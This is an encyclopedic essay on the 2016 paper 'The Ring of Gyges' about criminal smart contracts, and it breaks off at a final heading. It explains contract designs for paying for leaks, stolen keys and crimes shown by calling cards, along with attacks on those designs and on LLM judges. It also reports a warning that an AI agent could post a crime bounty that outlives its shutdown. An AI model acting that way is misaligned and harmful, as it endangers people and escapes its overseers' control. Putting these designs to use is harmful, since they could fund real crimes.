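# "The Ring of Gyges": Juels, Kosba and Shi's 2016 paper on criminal smart contracts

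## What the paper claimed and how it was first received

"The Ring of Gyges" is a 2016 computer security paper by Ari Juels of Cornell Tech, Ahmed Kosba of the University of Maryland and Elaine Shi of Cornell University. It is about smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out by fixed rules, without an operator. Juels, Kosba and Shi argued that such programs could let criminals who distrust each other trade fairly, in some cases soon. They called a program that pays for a crime or its proceeds a "criminal smart contract", and analysed contracts for leaking secrets, stealing cryptographic keys and committing physical crimes up to murder and terrorism. They meant the paper as a warning, and ended its abstract by urging policy and technical safeguards.

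### Ledgers, contracts and oracles

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, with no bank in charge. The computers put transactions in order and record them permanently, and anyone can read the ledger. Bitcoin, the first major cryptocurrency, uses a blockchain to track who owns how much.

Bitcoin's ledger lists users by account numbers, called addresses, instead of names, so payments are pseudonymous, which is weaker than anonymous. Researchers at the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), which Juels co-directs, gave an example in *By concealing identities, cryptocurrencies fuel cybercrime*, an article in The Conversation. The makers of WannaCry, a program that locked victims' files for ransom in 2017, told all victims to pay into the same three Bitcoin addresses. Investigators determined from the ledger alone that the extortionists could not tell which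 victims had paid.

The idea of a smart contract is older than Bitcoin. The computer scientist Nick Szabo described it in the 1990s using the example of a vending machine, which lets anybody with coins trade with it and has a lockbox in place of a shopkeeper. Ethereum, a blockchain that launched in July 2015, lets any user place a program in the ledger, where it executes whenever someone sends it a transaction. A simple example is a lottery program, which collects ticket payments in a pot and, after a closing date, sends the pot to a ticket holder picked at random. Because the program holds the money, no organiser can steal it. In *Contracts Ex Machina*, the legal scholars Werbach and Cornell (2017) wrote that companies were selling smart contracts as "a digital bypass around traditional contract law".

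The paper repeatedly uses two cryptographic tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. A commitment hides a message until the sender reveals it and prevents the sender from changing it before then. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, so a seller could prove that an encrypted file holds the right key without showing the key. A SNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that is quick to check, which matters on Ethereum because many computers check each other's results and users pay for the computation.

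A smart contract cannot access outside information on its own. A flight insurance contract, for example, needs an oracle, a service that supplies outside facts, to determine whether a plane was late. The oracle's signed output is an authenticated data feed. As Crypto Valley explained in notes to a podcast interview with Juels, relying on an oracle can require a lot of trust in whoever runs it, since a false report releases the money just as a true one would. Juels and Shi were also working on that problem. With three colleagues, they built Town Crier, a data feed that uses special Intel hardware to keep even its operator from altering the data.

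### The title and the drafts

The title comes from Plato's *Republic*, in which Glaucon tells of a shepherd who takes a gold ring from a corpse and discovers that it can make him invisible. He seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon argues that nobody who owned such a ring would stay honest, because people behave justly only for fear of the consequences. Bitcoin Magazine's *The Future of Smart Contracts* explained the parallel by saying that criminals who wore the ring would be beyond the reach of the police.

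The myth fits only half of the paper. Bitcoin already offered something close to invisibility. Two invisible people who want to do business with each other have a further problem, which is that neither can hold the other to a promise, and this is where smart contracts come in. (Even the shepherd needed the queen.)

The paper had at least three subtitles. The 2015 draft was subtitled "Using Smart Contracts for Crime", and a Korean article on smart contract security, *핀테크를 위한 스마트 컨트랙트 보안* (2015), listed it that September as "in submission". On 7 April 2016 Juels gave a talk at MIT titled *The Ring of Gyges: Understanding Criminal Smart Contracts*. A preprint with the final subtitle, "Investigating the Future of Criminal Smart Contracts", came out the same week. The paper then appeared in the proceedings of ACM CCS, a leading computer security conference, which met in Vienna from 24 to 28 October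 2016. Juels's publication list (2019) shows that the pages immediately before it in the same volume contain Town Crier, which describes a better data feed that criminal contracts could also use.

Between the 2015 draft and the published version, the subtitle changed from something like a manual's to something more like a forecast's, but the substance seems to have changed less. Brave New Coin's *Bitcoin and Criminal Smart Contracts* quoted the draft on how close each type of contract was to being practical. The authors called contracts for leaks "imminent possibilities", since Ethereum's programming language could already express them efficiently. Contracts for key theft needed modest extra support for SNARKs, and those for physical crimes would have to wait for a rich enough supply of data feeds. The published abstract keeps that order.

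### Why a criminal might want a smart contract

In a guest lecture, *The Jekyll and Hyde of Smart Contracts*, Juels (2018) introduced the problem of fair exchange with an example in which Alice wants to swap one unit of Ethereum's currency for ten of Bob's tokens. In a fair exchange, either both sides get what they were promised or neither does. If either person sends first, the other can keep everything. The usual remedy is a middleman who holds the payment until the trade is complete. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) points out that such arrangements typically require both parties to give up anonymity, so that a cheated party has someone to take to court.

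Criminals have the same problem, but a hacker whose client refuses to pay cannot sue. In *The ring of Gyges*, a blog summary of the paper, Colyer wrote that criminals instead use meetings in person, intermediaries and reputation systems.

All of these are dangerous, and Juels gave examples in his lecture. Master Splyntr, the administrator of the large cybercrime site DarkMarket, was an FBI agent. By Juels's account, Ross Ulbricht, who ran the illicit marketplace Silk Road, solicited six murders for hire, one of them from federal agents who then staged the killing. The police can build up a reputation as well as anyone, and they can also shut a marketplace down.

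A smart contract would replace the meeting, the middleman and the reputation. The client deposits a reward and specifies the evidence that will release it. Whoever supplies that evidence gets the money, and neither side has to know who the other is. There is no administrator who might turn out to work for the FBI. In a passage of the 2015 draft that PYMNTS quoted, Juels, Kosba and Shi wrote that "no one entity or small set of entities can interfere" once such a contract is in place. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto (2026)*, a later survey, suggests that smart contracts might supplant "honor among thieves".

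The client then needs no further contact with the deal. Colyer lists this as a separate advantage because it leaves investigators fewer leads. Juels claimed this was true of most criminal smart contracts, though not all.

Juels, Kosba and Shi used an analogy with Bitcoin to address whether criminals would adopt smart contracts. They credited Bitcoin with stimulating ransomware, money laundering and illicit trade. Extortion by software goes back at least to the PC Cyborg Trojan of 1989, which Juels showed in his lecture, but CryptoLocker, a later program that took ransoms in Bitcoin, had "purportedly" earned hundreds of millions of dollars. The analogy suggested that programmable payments might help criminals even more than pseudonymous payments alone had.

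The analogy with extortion is suggestive but incomplete. An extortionist needs only a way to collect payment, but a client who pays for a crime through a smart contract also needs a rule that a program can check and the other party cannot game, which is hard to write.

### Commission-fairness

The paper defines its own version of fair exchange between criminals, called commission-fairness, in which either the crime is committed and its perpetrator is paid, or neither happens. The payment must also be "commensurate", so a contract that pays in full for something useless to the client is not commission-fair. A program controls only the money and cannot prevent an unpaid crime, so a designer can only aim for payment that follows the crime closely enough for both sides to risk the deal.

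Colyer stressed that a contract can look like a fair exchange and still let one party cheat. For example, suppose Bob offers a used camera for $200 and Alice puts the money into a smart contract.

- If the contract pays Bob when Alice confirms delivery, Alice can keep the camera and never confirm.
- If it pays Bob after two weeks unless Alice complains, Alice can complain about a perfectly good camera.
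- If it pays when an oracle reports that the courier has delivered the parcel, Bob can post a brick.

In all of these cases, the program follows its rules exactly, but the rules test only a proxy for what Alice and Bob want, such as a click or a line on a tracking page, and one of them controls that proxy. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* instead looks for rules that make honesty more profitable for a rational trader. If the rules fail, Alice and Bob can still go to court, but two criminals can't, and Colyer noted that criminals risk losing their liberty as well as their money.

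The designer of a criminal smart contract therefore has to assume that nearly anyone involved may cheat. Woodward (2016), in *No Honour Among Thieves (or Assassins)*, set out the assumptions behind the paper's designs. The blockchain records transactions accurately, but every transaction is visible. Either party may break the agreed procedure or abandon it halfway. A party may also collude with miners, the people whose computers add transactions to the blockchain, to influence what it records.

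Under those assumptions the obvious designs fail. In a passage that Colyer quotes, Juels and colleagues conceded that building these contracts is "not as straightforward as it might seem", but added that new cryptographic techniques could make them feasible and even practical. A criminal who copied the obvious design would probably get cheated, which is somewhat reassuring. But to show that the threat was serious, Juels and colleagues had to repair the designs, and they published the repairs.

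### Reactions from 2015 to 2018

In August 2015, more than a year before the Vienna conference, Simonite reported on the draft for *MIT Technology Review* in *Bitcoin's Dark Side Could Get Darker*, with a bounty for hacking a website as the main example. Juels told Simonite that "in some ways this is the perfect vehicle for criminal acts", because smart contracts are meant to create trust where it is otherwise hard to establish.

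Gavin Wood, then Ethereum's chief technology officer, said that legitimate companies were planning to use the platform but conceded that others could use it illegally. He imagined a version of Uber that handles payments with no company in the middle. A condensed repost of Simonite's article presents this service as one of the illegal possibilities, while Bitcoin Magazine presented it as a positive social change, next to similar remarks about eBay and Airbnb by Ethereum's communications officer, Ken Kappler. Both descriptions could be right. A taxi service without a company leaves a regulator with nobody to license or fine, and Bitcoin Magazine remarked that such systems would be nearly impossible to legislate against. Wood found the prospect "exciting". He and Juels disagreed only about emphasis, since both thought that removing the middleman would help lawful and unlawful uses alike.

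Much of the remaining coverage repeated Simonite's story. PYMNTS, a payments trade publication, and NewsBTC's *Can Criminals Take Advantage of Blockchain Smart Contracts?* both reprinted the "perfect vehicle" remark. Brave New Coin went further and discussed the paper alongside Hawk, a system that Kosba, Shi and other colleagues had designed to hide the details of smart contract payments from the public ledger. It observed that the two together could help a criminal economy grow. That was a fair point, because Hawk would let investigators see less of the payment information they had used against Bitcoin criminals.

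Juels, Kosba and Shi still did not favour banning smart contracts, which they wrote would be "neither sensible nor, in all likelihood, possible". The sentence is in the 2015 draft, and Colyer quotes it from the published paper. A ban would not be sensible because smart contracts have valuable lawful uses; the draft mentions new financial instruments that parties could trade directly with each other. The doubt that a ban is possible follows from the paper's argument, since a system in which nobody can interfere with a contract is also hard for a government to interfere with. They said it was an urgent open question how to guard against the most dangerous contracts and keep the rest.

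Woodward, a security researcher who read the preprint in April 2016, took the same view of a ban and admitted that the paper explored ideas "I had never thought of". But Woodward also wrote that the contracts would appear to let criminals operate "with complete impunity". That goes too far, because Woodward's own list of assumptions includes a ledger that everyone can read, and the data feeds needed for physical crimes did not exist. The IC3 researchers were more cautious in The Conversation in 2017. They wrote that criminal smart contracts had "not yet come about" because smart contracts could not easily obtain trustworthy data about crimes in a form that programs can use, but they still expected such contracts to appear eventually.

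Colyer's summary calls the paper a "good case study" for anyone who designs smart contracts, because the participants may be wholly untrustworthy and a mistake can put them in prison. A lawful contract that could withstand such conditions would be robust. Juels, Kosba and Shi had similarly suggested that their techniques could serve beneficial contracts too.

Jim Bell, who wrote the essay "Assassination Politics", raised a different kind of objection. Some time after July 2018, he sent the paper's authors a letter titled *Your paper on criminal contracts* and posted it to the Cypherpunks mailing list, a forum for cryptography activists. Bell complained that they did not clearly separate victimless crimes, which are wrong only because the law forbids them, from crimes with victims. He added that governments would naturally call any system that threatened to destroy them "criminal".

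Bell was hardly neutral, having advocated such a system for that purpose. The complaint is weak against most of the paper's examples, since everyone would agree that arson and murder have victims. It is stronger against the contracts for leaks, which Juels, Kosba and Shi compared to WikiLeaks and which a whistleblower could use as well as a thief. Although the mechanism protects a whistleblower and a seller of stolen films alike, the distinction matters a great deal for safeguards, because anyone with the power to block criminal smart contracts would have to decide which crimes count.

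## Contracts for leaked secrets and stolen keys

PublicLeaks, the paper's contract for leaks, lets someone with a confidential file charge for making it public. The file might be an unreleased film, a company's source code or a government document. The contract works much like a crowdfunding campaign. Many people pledge money, the seller collects the total, and then everyone can read the file, including people who paid nothing.

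Information is awkward to sell even when the sale is legal. A buyer can't inspect a secret without learning it, and a buyer who has learned it has little reason to pay. Colyer lists three problems that the contract had to solve:

- The seller may not have the material at all.
- The seller may collect the money but delay the release until the material is worthless, for example until the film is in cinemas.
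- The seller may hold back part of it, such as the film's last twenty minutes.

### How PublicLeaks works

The seller cuts the file into segments and encrypts each with its own key. The keys all derive from one master key, so anyone who learns the master key can read the whole file. The seller posts the encrypted segments publicly and gives the contract a digital fingerprint of each one, a commitment to the master key, and a closing date. After that, the seller can't swap in a different file or key.

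The contract then picks some segments at random. The seller has to publish the keys to those segments, along with zero-knowledge proofs that the keys come from the committed master key. Anyone can now read the sample, and interested buyers can pledge money, which the contract holds.

The seller decides whether the pledges are high enough. To accept them, the seller has to publish the master key. The contract checks the key against the commitment and, if it matches, pays out all the pledges. If the seller has not accepted by the closing date, the donors can take their money back.

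This deals well with withholding, because the seller is paid only after publishing the master key, which opens every segment. It also limits delay. A seller can still wait until the closing date, but donors know that date before they pledge and would have little reason to back a film leak that closes after the premiere.

### What a sample can miss

It is harder for donors to tell whether the file is worth buying. The zero-knowledge proofs show where the revealed keys came from, but not the quality of the segments that are still encrypted, so donors can judge that only from the sample.

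Suppose a file has 100 segments, 10 of them worthless, and the contract opens 10 at random. The first segment opened has a 90/100 chance of being good. If it is, the second has an 89/99 chance, and so on down to 81/91 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives about 0.33, so the sample misses all the worthless segments about 33% of the time.

Sampling is much better at catching gross fraud than small fraud. If 30 of the 100 segments are worthless, the same sample misses them all only about 2% of the time. If only one is worthless, the sample misses it 90% of the time. That segment could be the only one that matters, because the value of a file about a company takeover may lie in one number, whereas a film's value is spread over its whole length. The seller also faces a 10% chance that the sample gives that number away for free.

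A sample can't show that a document is genuine, either. Viewers can tell whether a film is the one they wanted, but a good forgery of an internal memo reads just like a real one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* discusses a possible way around this as a future risk. An employee who stole data from a company's internal network could use an oracle to prove anonymously where it came from, and an AI model could price the data.

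### Who would pay?

Since everyone gets the file in the end, each person is best off letting others pay for it. Wang, Bracciali and colleagues argued in *Randomness Invalidates Criminal Smart Contracts* (2019) that this makes PublicLeaks much less dangerous than it looks. They noted that Juels, Kosba and Shi had not dealt with the problem in detail.

To estimate how often a sale would succeed, Wang and colleagues built a modified version of the contract. In their model, the seller puts down a deposit, some sellers cheat, and some release the film even when pledges fall slightly short. They used PRISM, a program for analysing systems that involve chance, to calculate the highest probability of each outcome. When more than half of the audience pledged, and pledged enough, the sale succeeded about 90% of the time. But they thought 30% was a more realistic share, because about 70% of users of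 Gnutella, a file-sharing network, contributed nothing. With 30% pledging, the probability of success was at most 25%.

I would not put much weight on the 25%.

The 30% figure comes from a file-sharing network whose users could download files without sharing any, whereas the model assumes that only people who pledge can watch the film. Without free-riding, more of the audience should be willing to pay. The result also would not apply to a leak funded by one or two wealthy backers. Still, Wang and colleagues are right that guaranteeing payment does not create demand.

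### Darkleaks and private sales

PublicLeaks had a working predecessor in Darkleaks, a Bitcoin marketplace for secrets that members of unSystem, a crypto-anarchist collective, announced in February 2015. According to CoinDesk's *Meet Darkleaks, a Bitcoin-Powered Black Market for Secrets* (2015), the software was still in early testing. Buyers and sellers could not communicate, and nobody settled disputes. Amir Taaki, its systems developer, told CoinDesk that the concept was "ethical" and that he hoped paying insiders to reveal information would undermine businesses that depend on secrecy.

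Darkleaks also split a document into encrypted segments and opened a random sample. Help Net Security's *Darkleaks* explains that each segment had its own Bitcoin address, to which buyers sent money. Anyone who spends money from such an address has to publish its public key, which Darkleaks buyers needed to decrypt the segment. The seller therefore could not collect the money for a segment without making it readable.

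This was a clever use of Bitcoin's limited programming features, but it left two of Colyer's three problems unsolved. The seller chose when to collect, and could wait until the material was stale. Each segment also had a separate address, so the seller could collect payment for some segments and never release the others. Help Net Security describes no deadline or refund.

The secret that controlled each address was a hash, or fingerprint, of the segment. In principle, a film studio with an identical copy of the file could have computed the same secrets and taken the buyers' money. Dishonest sellers were a more obvious danger, and *Decentralized Cryptographic Information Black Market*, an article on a Harvard blog, predicted that scammers would soon overrun the site.

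Colyer points out that Darkleaks could leak secrets only to the public. PublicLeaks has a private variant, in which the seller encrypts the master key for one purchaser and proves to the contract that the encrypted message is correct. Onlookers can see that a sale took place but can't read the file. A sole purchaser can't free-ride on anyone, but has no assurance that the seller won't sell the secret again.

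Darkleaks did not support private sales, but they were possible on Bitcoin. *Recurring Contingent Service Payment* (2022) describes one method, called zero-knowledge contingent payment. The seller sends the buyer an encrypted secret, a hash of the key and a proof that this key decrypts the secret. The buyer then locks up a payment that the seller can collect only by revealing the key.

Lawful sellers of data face the same difficulties, and researchers have designed similar contracts for them. *Decentralized Fair Exchange with Advertising* (2025) covers sales in which the buyer sees a preview first, and *PriME-Deal* (2026) combines random checks, the release of a key and refunds. These designs support the 2016 paper's suggestion that its techniques could have beneficial uses.

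### KeyTheft and the trouble with a simple bounty

The paper's second contract, KeyTheft, offers a reward for a stolen private key. Colyer's example of a victim is a certificate authority, which vouches for the identity of websites by signing certificates with a private key. Browsers check the signatures with the matching public key, so someone who stole the private key could sign a certificate for a fake bank website that browsers would accept.

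A private key is easier to check than a film because a program can test whether it matches a given public key. The client therefore needs no sample and can't receive a forgery. Colyer describes two attacks that defeat the obvious contract, which pays the first person to deliver the matching key.

In a revoke-and-claim attack, the victim collects the reward. The certificate authority revokes its own key (publicly declares it invalid) and then submits it to the contract. The key matches, so the contract pays the organisation that the client wanted to harm. This simple bounty is not commission-fair, because it pays in full for a key that nobody can use. An authority that revokes its key has to replace it and the certificates that depend on it. But a larger reward, which a client might offer to attract a skilled thief, also gives the authority more reason to revoke.

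In a rushing attack, the client cheats the thief out of the reward. Before the blockchain records the thief's claim, the client learns the key from it and submits a second claim with the same key under another name. If the client can influence the order in which the network processes transactions, the second claim is processed first, and the client ends up with both the key and the reward.

### The paper's two answers

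Juels, Kosba and Shi countered revoke-and-claim by making the reward depend on how long the key stays valid. The contract accepts evidence of a revocation at any time, from the client or from a third party who earns a small fee for it. An early revocation reduces the payment.

Colyer doubted that this fully works and thought a victim who revokes the key and immediately submits a claim would still have a good chance of getting paid before anyone reports the revocation. The doubt seems sound if the contract pays soon after the claim. If the contract holds the money for longer, there is time for someone to report the revocation, but the client could then cheat the thief. After using the key, the client could anonymously warn the victim, who would revoke it, and the client would keep the rest of the reward. Because both the victim and the client can influence how long a key stays valid, that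 duration is an imperfect measure of what the thief delivered.

The answer to rushing is more convincing. The thief first submits a commitment to the claim, which hides the key. Once the blockchain has recorded the commitment, the thief opens it and receives the reward. By the time the client can read the key, it is too late to submit a claim ahead of the thief's. Colyer assumed that the commitment reserves the reward for the thief, but did not find this stated explicitly in the paper.

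This technique also has lawful uses. *Reactive Key Loss Protection in Blockchains* proposes a contract with similar stages for people who have lost the key to their own funds. The designer of such a contract also has to account for front-running, which means getting a transaction processed before somebody else's.

Another drawback of a public bounty for the client is that the victim can read it. A cautious authority might replace its key as soon as the offer appeared, without trying to collect the bounty. Colyer mentions that the paper discusses both contracts with several victims at once and false "cover claims", which leave a victim unsure whether anyone has delivered the key. These would make it harder for a victim to know how to respond, but the victim could still revoke the key as a precaution.

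### When Ethereum could run them

Juels, Kosba and Shi wrote in their 2015 draft that programmers could already write PublicLeaks and its private variant in Serpent, then an Ethereum language, but that KeyTheft still needed better support for SNARKs. In a passage quoted by Brave New Coin, they added that their experiments had shown the necessary proofs to be "well within reach". Neither Brave New Coin nor Colyer reports measured costs. In the published abstract, they wrote that Ethereum's language could already express SNARKs and that they expected extensions to make them efficient.

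That was a fair description of the problem. Ethereum measures computation in units called gas and limits how much gas each block of transactions can use. In February 2017, Buterin and Reitwiessner wrote in *EIP-197* that Ethereum could use SNARKs in theory, but that they used too much gas to fit within the limit. They proposed a built-in function for the pairing check, a central calculation in verifying a SNARK.

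Ethereum adopted the function in its Byzantium upgrade. The Ethereum Foundation's *Byzantium HF Announcement* (2017) scheduled the upgrade for 16 October 2017, at block 4,370,000, and listed the pairing check among the changes "permitting ZK-Snarks". *ethereum.forks.byzantium*, part of the foundation's technical specification, gives the same block and date. The support KeyTheft needed therefore arrived about a year after the Vienna conference.

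SNARKs were still fairly expensive to verify. The pairing check cost 100,000 gas plus 80,000 for each pair of points, or 420,000 gas for four pairs. Salazar Cardozo and Williamson (2018), in *EIP-1108*, argued that faster software had made this price too high, and proposed cutting the four-pair check to 181,000 gas. They had lawful uses in mind, such as confidential payments, and expected the cost of checking a typical confidential transaction to fall from 820,000 gas to 197,000. Buterin and Reitwiessner had also wanted SNARKs for privacy and for handling more transactions. Ethereum's developers had good reasons to add the extension that the paper had anticipated for KeyTheft, because it was useful to many other people.

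## Crimes proved by a calling card and a data feed

PublicLeaks and KeyTheft pay for files and keys, which a program can check by calculation. A smart contract has no direct access to the physical world, so to pay someone for setting a fire or breaking a window, it needs a trusted report that the crime happened and some way to tell who did it.

An oracle can report a crime to a contract by relaying the news. But everyone can read the news, so if the contract paid whoever claimed responsibility after the report came out, any reader could claim. The culprit knows things that readers don't, but the contract can't check them if the news never mentioned them.

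Juels, Kosba and Shi's solution uses a calling card, which Colyer defines as an "unpredictable feature" of a crime that has not happened yet, such as its time and place. Someone who recorded that feature in advance was probably involved. Colyer wrote that calling cards and authenticated data feeds together could support a wide variety of criminal smart contracts. "The Ring of Gyges" warned that these could include arson, murder and terrorism.

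### The red balloon

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the 2026 survey that Juels edited with Giulia Fanti, explains the procedure with a much milder crime. In its example, a contract offers a reward for vandalising the Washington Monument, and someone decides to attach a giant red balloon to it.

1. The vandal sends the contract a commitment to the words "Red Balloon".
2. The vandal flies the balloon from the monument.
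3. News outlets report it.
4. The vandal opens the commitment, which reveals the words.
5. The contract asks, through an oracle, whether a red balloon features in recent news about vandalism of the monument.
6. If the answer is yes, the contract pays the vandal.

The blockchain shows that the commitment came before the balloon, and the vandal can't change the words afterwards to fit the news. The commitment also keeps the words secret until the vandal has acted. If the vandal had posted them openly, other people could have copied them into their own claims, and the police would have known what to look for.

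### Defacing a website

In Colyer's account, the paper's example is a contract for defacing a website. The client names the site and a statement that must appear on it. A data feed supplies signed, dated copies of web pages. Colyer mentions that the feed could be a signed version of an existing archive of hacked websites, such as Zone-H.

This crime is easy for a simple program to check because it takes place on a computer and leaves a text that can be compared with the one the client asked for. Few other crimes do, so Juels, Kosba and Shi expected in their 2015 draft that contracts for physical crimes would have to wait for better data feeds.

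Even an archived copy of a page doesn't show whether a hacker or the site's owner changed it. An owner who saw the offer could display the statement briefly, let the archive record it and try to collect the reward. This resembles the revoke-and-claim attack on KeyTheft, but it would be easier for the victim, since deleting a sentence takes less work than replacing a certificate authority's key.

### Where the scheme breaks

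A calling card is only useful if it is hard to guess. Suppose many people expect an attack on a monument in the next 30 days, and the contract accepts the date as a calling card. A bluffer could submit 30 commitments, one for each day, and be sure that one was right. The contract could not detect that they all came from one person, because anyone can open many addresses. If the card also had to give the hour, there would be 720 possibilities, and 30 random guesses would succeed only about 4% of the time.

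But a more precise detail is also less likely to appear in the news. Reporters would mention a giant red balloon on the Washington Monument, but they might not mention the exact hour of a burglary. Detectives sometimes keep a detail from the press so that they can recognise false confessions, and this would also stop a contract from verifying that detail. If nobody reports the crime, the culprit can't prove it and doesn't get paid. The criminal therefore has to trust reporters to publish the right fact, even though the system was supposed to remove the middleman.

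The news report can also be false. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that an oracle can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it rained. Federal agents fooled Ross Ulbricht of Silk Road with a staged killing, but to make a contract pay out, they would also need a news outlet to report the killing as real.

A lawful bet has already paid out on false data. Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events, used a map by the Institute for the Study of War to settle bets on the war in Ukraine. In November 2025, 404 Media reported, someone edited the map to show a false Russian advance on the city of Myrnohrad. The bet paid out, and the advance then disappeared from the map. Responsible Statecraft said one of the institute's staff had apparently made the edit. The institute has since pointed out that its map does not show the battlefield in real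 time, and it now marks the map while staff are editing it.

People with money at stake may also put pressure on the source. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, Fabian (2026) described the pressure he faced after reporting for The Times of Israel that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh. People had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and intercepted missiles did not count. Some who had bet against a strike wanted Fabian to write that the missile had been intercepted. One said that the report would cost them $900,000, and threatened Fabian and his family. Another offered a fellow journalist a share of the winnings to persuade Fabian. Fabian refused and went to the police.

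Neither case involved a criminal smart contract, but a criminal whose reward depended on one sentence in a news report would have the same reason to threaten or bribe the reporter. An oracle's operator could also refuse to answer, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* proposes as a safeguard.

### Bell's prize for a prediction

Jim Bell described a related scheme in the mid-1990s in *Assassination Politics*. An organisation would collect anonymous donations and award them to whoever correctly predicted the date of a named official's death. As with a calling card, the predictor would submit an encrypted prediction before the death and reveal it afterwards.

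Bell's scheme pays only for the prediction. Winners would not have to prove, or even claim, that they had caused the death, and Bell wanted the organisation to have no way of knowing whether they had. He argued that donors and organisers would then probably not be breaking the law, since they were only rewarding a good guess. A news account in the archives of the Politech mailing list, however, described the winner as "presumably the assassin".

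The client of a criminal smart contract wants to pay the person who carried out the crime, and commission-fairness requires that the crime took place. Bell's organisation would pay even if the official died naturally on the predicted day, though Bell wanted predictors to put up money with each guess to discourage them from trying dates at random. A calling card is supposed to distinguish the person who committed the crime from someone who only guessed the date correctly.

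A calling card is a prediction, and a correct one proves only that somebody knew or guessed what would happen. An accomplice, or anyone who overheard the plan, could submit it as easily as the culprit. The paper's scheme makes a lucky guess less likely, but it can't prove responsibility the way a matching private key proves that a thief has delivered the right key.

### A language model as judge

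The 2016 design needed data that a program could match exactly, and news reports rarely come in that form. One reporter might write "red balloon", another might write "a huge scarlet inflatable", and a third might mention a red balloon that a child lost near the monument. A simple search for "red balloon" would reject the second report and accept the third.

A large language model can read all three and judge whether they support the claim. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* calls this step adjudication and considers language models one of the most promising ways to automate it.

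The survey describes an experiment in which GPT-4o did similar work for prediction markets, settling 1,660 Polymarket questions and getting 89.3% right. It was right on 99.7% of sports questions, which have clear, official results. People who submit answers to the oracle that Polymarket uses were right 98.2% of the time.

In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave three models the same retrieved news and had them settle 1,189 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. The best model got 82.4% right, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence got 83.4%. The vote helped little because the models tended to make the same mistakes. When the models debated first, accuracy fell to about 76%, because models that were confident but wrong led others to change correct answers.

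These were small or older models, so the figures probably understate what a current model could do. Checking a calling card may also be easier than settling a typical bet, because once a clear report exists, finding out whether it mentions a red balloon is a simple reading task.

However, the tests leave out people who try to fool the judge, and a criminal contract would attract them. A bluffer could commit to a vague phrase such as "something colourful" and hope that the model would accept it, whereas a program that compares texts exactly would reject it. The model's ability to understand different wordings therefore helps bluffers as well as genuine claimants.

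Vague wording causes trouble for human judges too. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a Polymarket question about whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. More than $200 million had been traded on the question. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and traders disagreed about whether that was a suit. Polymarket leaves such disputes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token, who decided that the outfit was not a suit. Across 259 disputed questions, the best model that Wen and colleagues tested agreed with the vote 89.6% of the time, though the voters may have been wrong.

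A lawful market can use models for easy questions and people for the rest. Kota found that when all three models agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.9% of the time, but this covered only 47% of the questions. A criminal contract could send the remaining questions to human judges only if people were willing to decide whether a crime qualified for the reward. Those judges would be middlemen, and would bring back the risks that the contract was meant to avoid.

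The client could also be an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to pursue a task on its own. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, Marino and Juels (2025) warned that such an agent might post a bounty for a crime. Whoever took the job might not know that the client was a machine, and the offer could stay open after someone shut the agent down. Marino and Juels acknowledged that critics consider such fears overblown and that better safety methods might prevent this.

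### *The Oracle* and Juels's view in 2024

Juels dramatised the paper in a thriller, *The Oracle*, which came out in February 2024. A group called the Delphians, devoted to the god Apollo, publishes a smart contract that offers a reward for killing an archaeology professor. The hero, who develops oracle software, soon learns that he is also a target. According to net.wars' review, the contract searches news sources for words likely to appear in a report of the death.

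The FBI asks the hero to make his own oracle report something false. He objects that subverting a system built to be free of government interference would be a greater wrong, even if it saved a life, according to Blockworks' *How a smart contract gets away with murder*. The scene dramatizes the dilemma that the paper had left open.

Juels told CoinDesk in 2024 that contracts like those in the novel were "not possible with today's infrastructure" but were at least plausible with existing technology. Since he began writing, powerful language models had arrived that could judge whether a crime had occurred and who should get the reward. But nobody had yet connected such a model to a blockchain so that it was as hard to stop as a smart contract. He expected this to take "at least a few years".

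Juels made the same distinction in a Blockworks opinion piece, *What can blockchain do for AI?*, writing that criminals could "in principle" launch such contracts with the paper's techniques and an oracle that had access to a model like ChatGPT. The contracts were not yet possible on the blockchains of the time. He told CoinDesk that he was fairly optimistic about AI disasters in general, and compared them with the Y2K bug, the computer date problem that many people had expected to cause chaos in 2000.

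The 2026 survey still listed these contracts as a future risk, but it noted that modern oracle systems could already run programs outside the blockchain and return verified results, and that their operators could extend them to AI models. This was much of the infrastructure that Juels had said was missing.

### Private data instead of a calling card

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* also describes contracts that would work without the news, using an oracle to prove anonymously where the evidence came from, as in the sale of stolen company data discussed with PublicLeaks. An e-mail harasser could prove this way that the messages were real, and a language model could assess how effective the campaign had been. The harasser would not need a calling card, because access to the private messages would already connect them to the crime.

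This would avoid two weaknesses of the balloon scheme. A crime would no longer have to appear in the news, and a bluffer could not win with a lucky guess. The survey also describes a possible bounty for exposing a whistleblower, which someone with access to the complaint could claim by proving where the document came from.

The proof would still show only where a document came from. An employee who can copy a document from a company's network may also be able to put a forged one there, and the oracle would correctly report that it came from the company.

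## Countermeasures and what happened after 2016

The main safeguard Juels, Kosba and Shi proposed was to make smart contracts "trustee-neutralizable", meaning that someone would have the power to remove them from the blockchain. According to Colyer, this power could belong to a single authority, a quorum of authorities, or some set of the system's participants.

Requiring a quorum would make the power to remove contracts harder to abuse. If removal took three of five trustees, two corrupt trustees could neither censor a lawful contract nor protect a criminal one. Requiring all five would make censorship harder still, but any one trustee could then keep a murder contract running.

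Colyer says users would stay anonymous but doesn't explain how. Presumably the trustees would need to identify only the contract. They could cancel the reward for an arson without learning who had offered it. This would protect lawful users' privacy, but it would also leave the person who offered the reward free to try again.

The proposal conflicts with a main attraction of smart contracts, which is that nobody can interfere with them. Trustees who can stop a bounty for arson can also stop a fund for political dissidents. Colyer was "really not sure" that people would accept this. Criminals could also move to a blockchain that had no trustees.

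### The DAO

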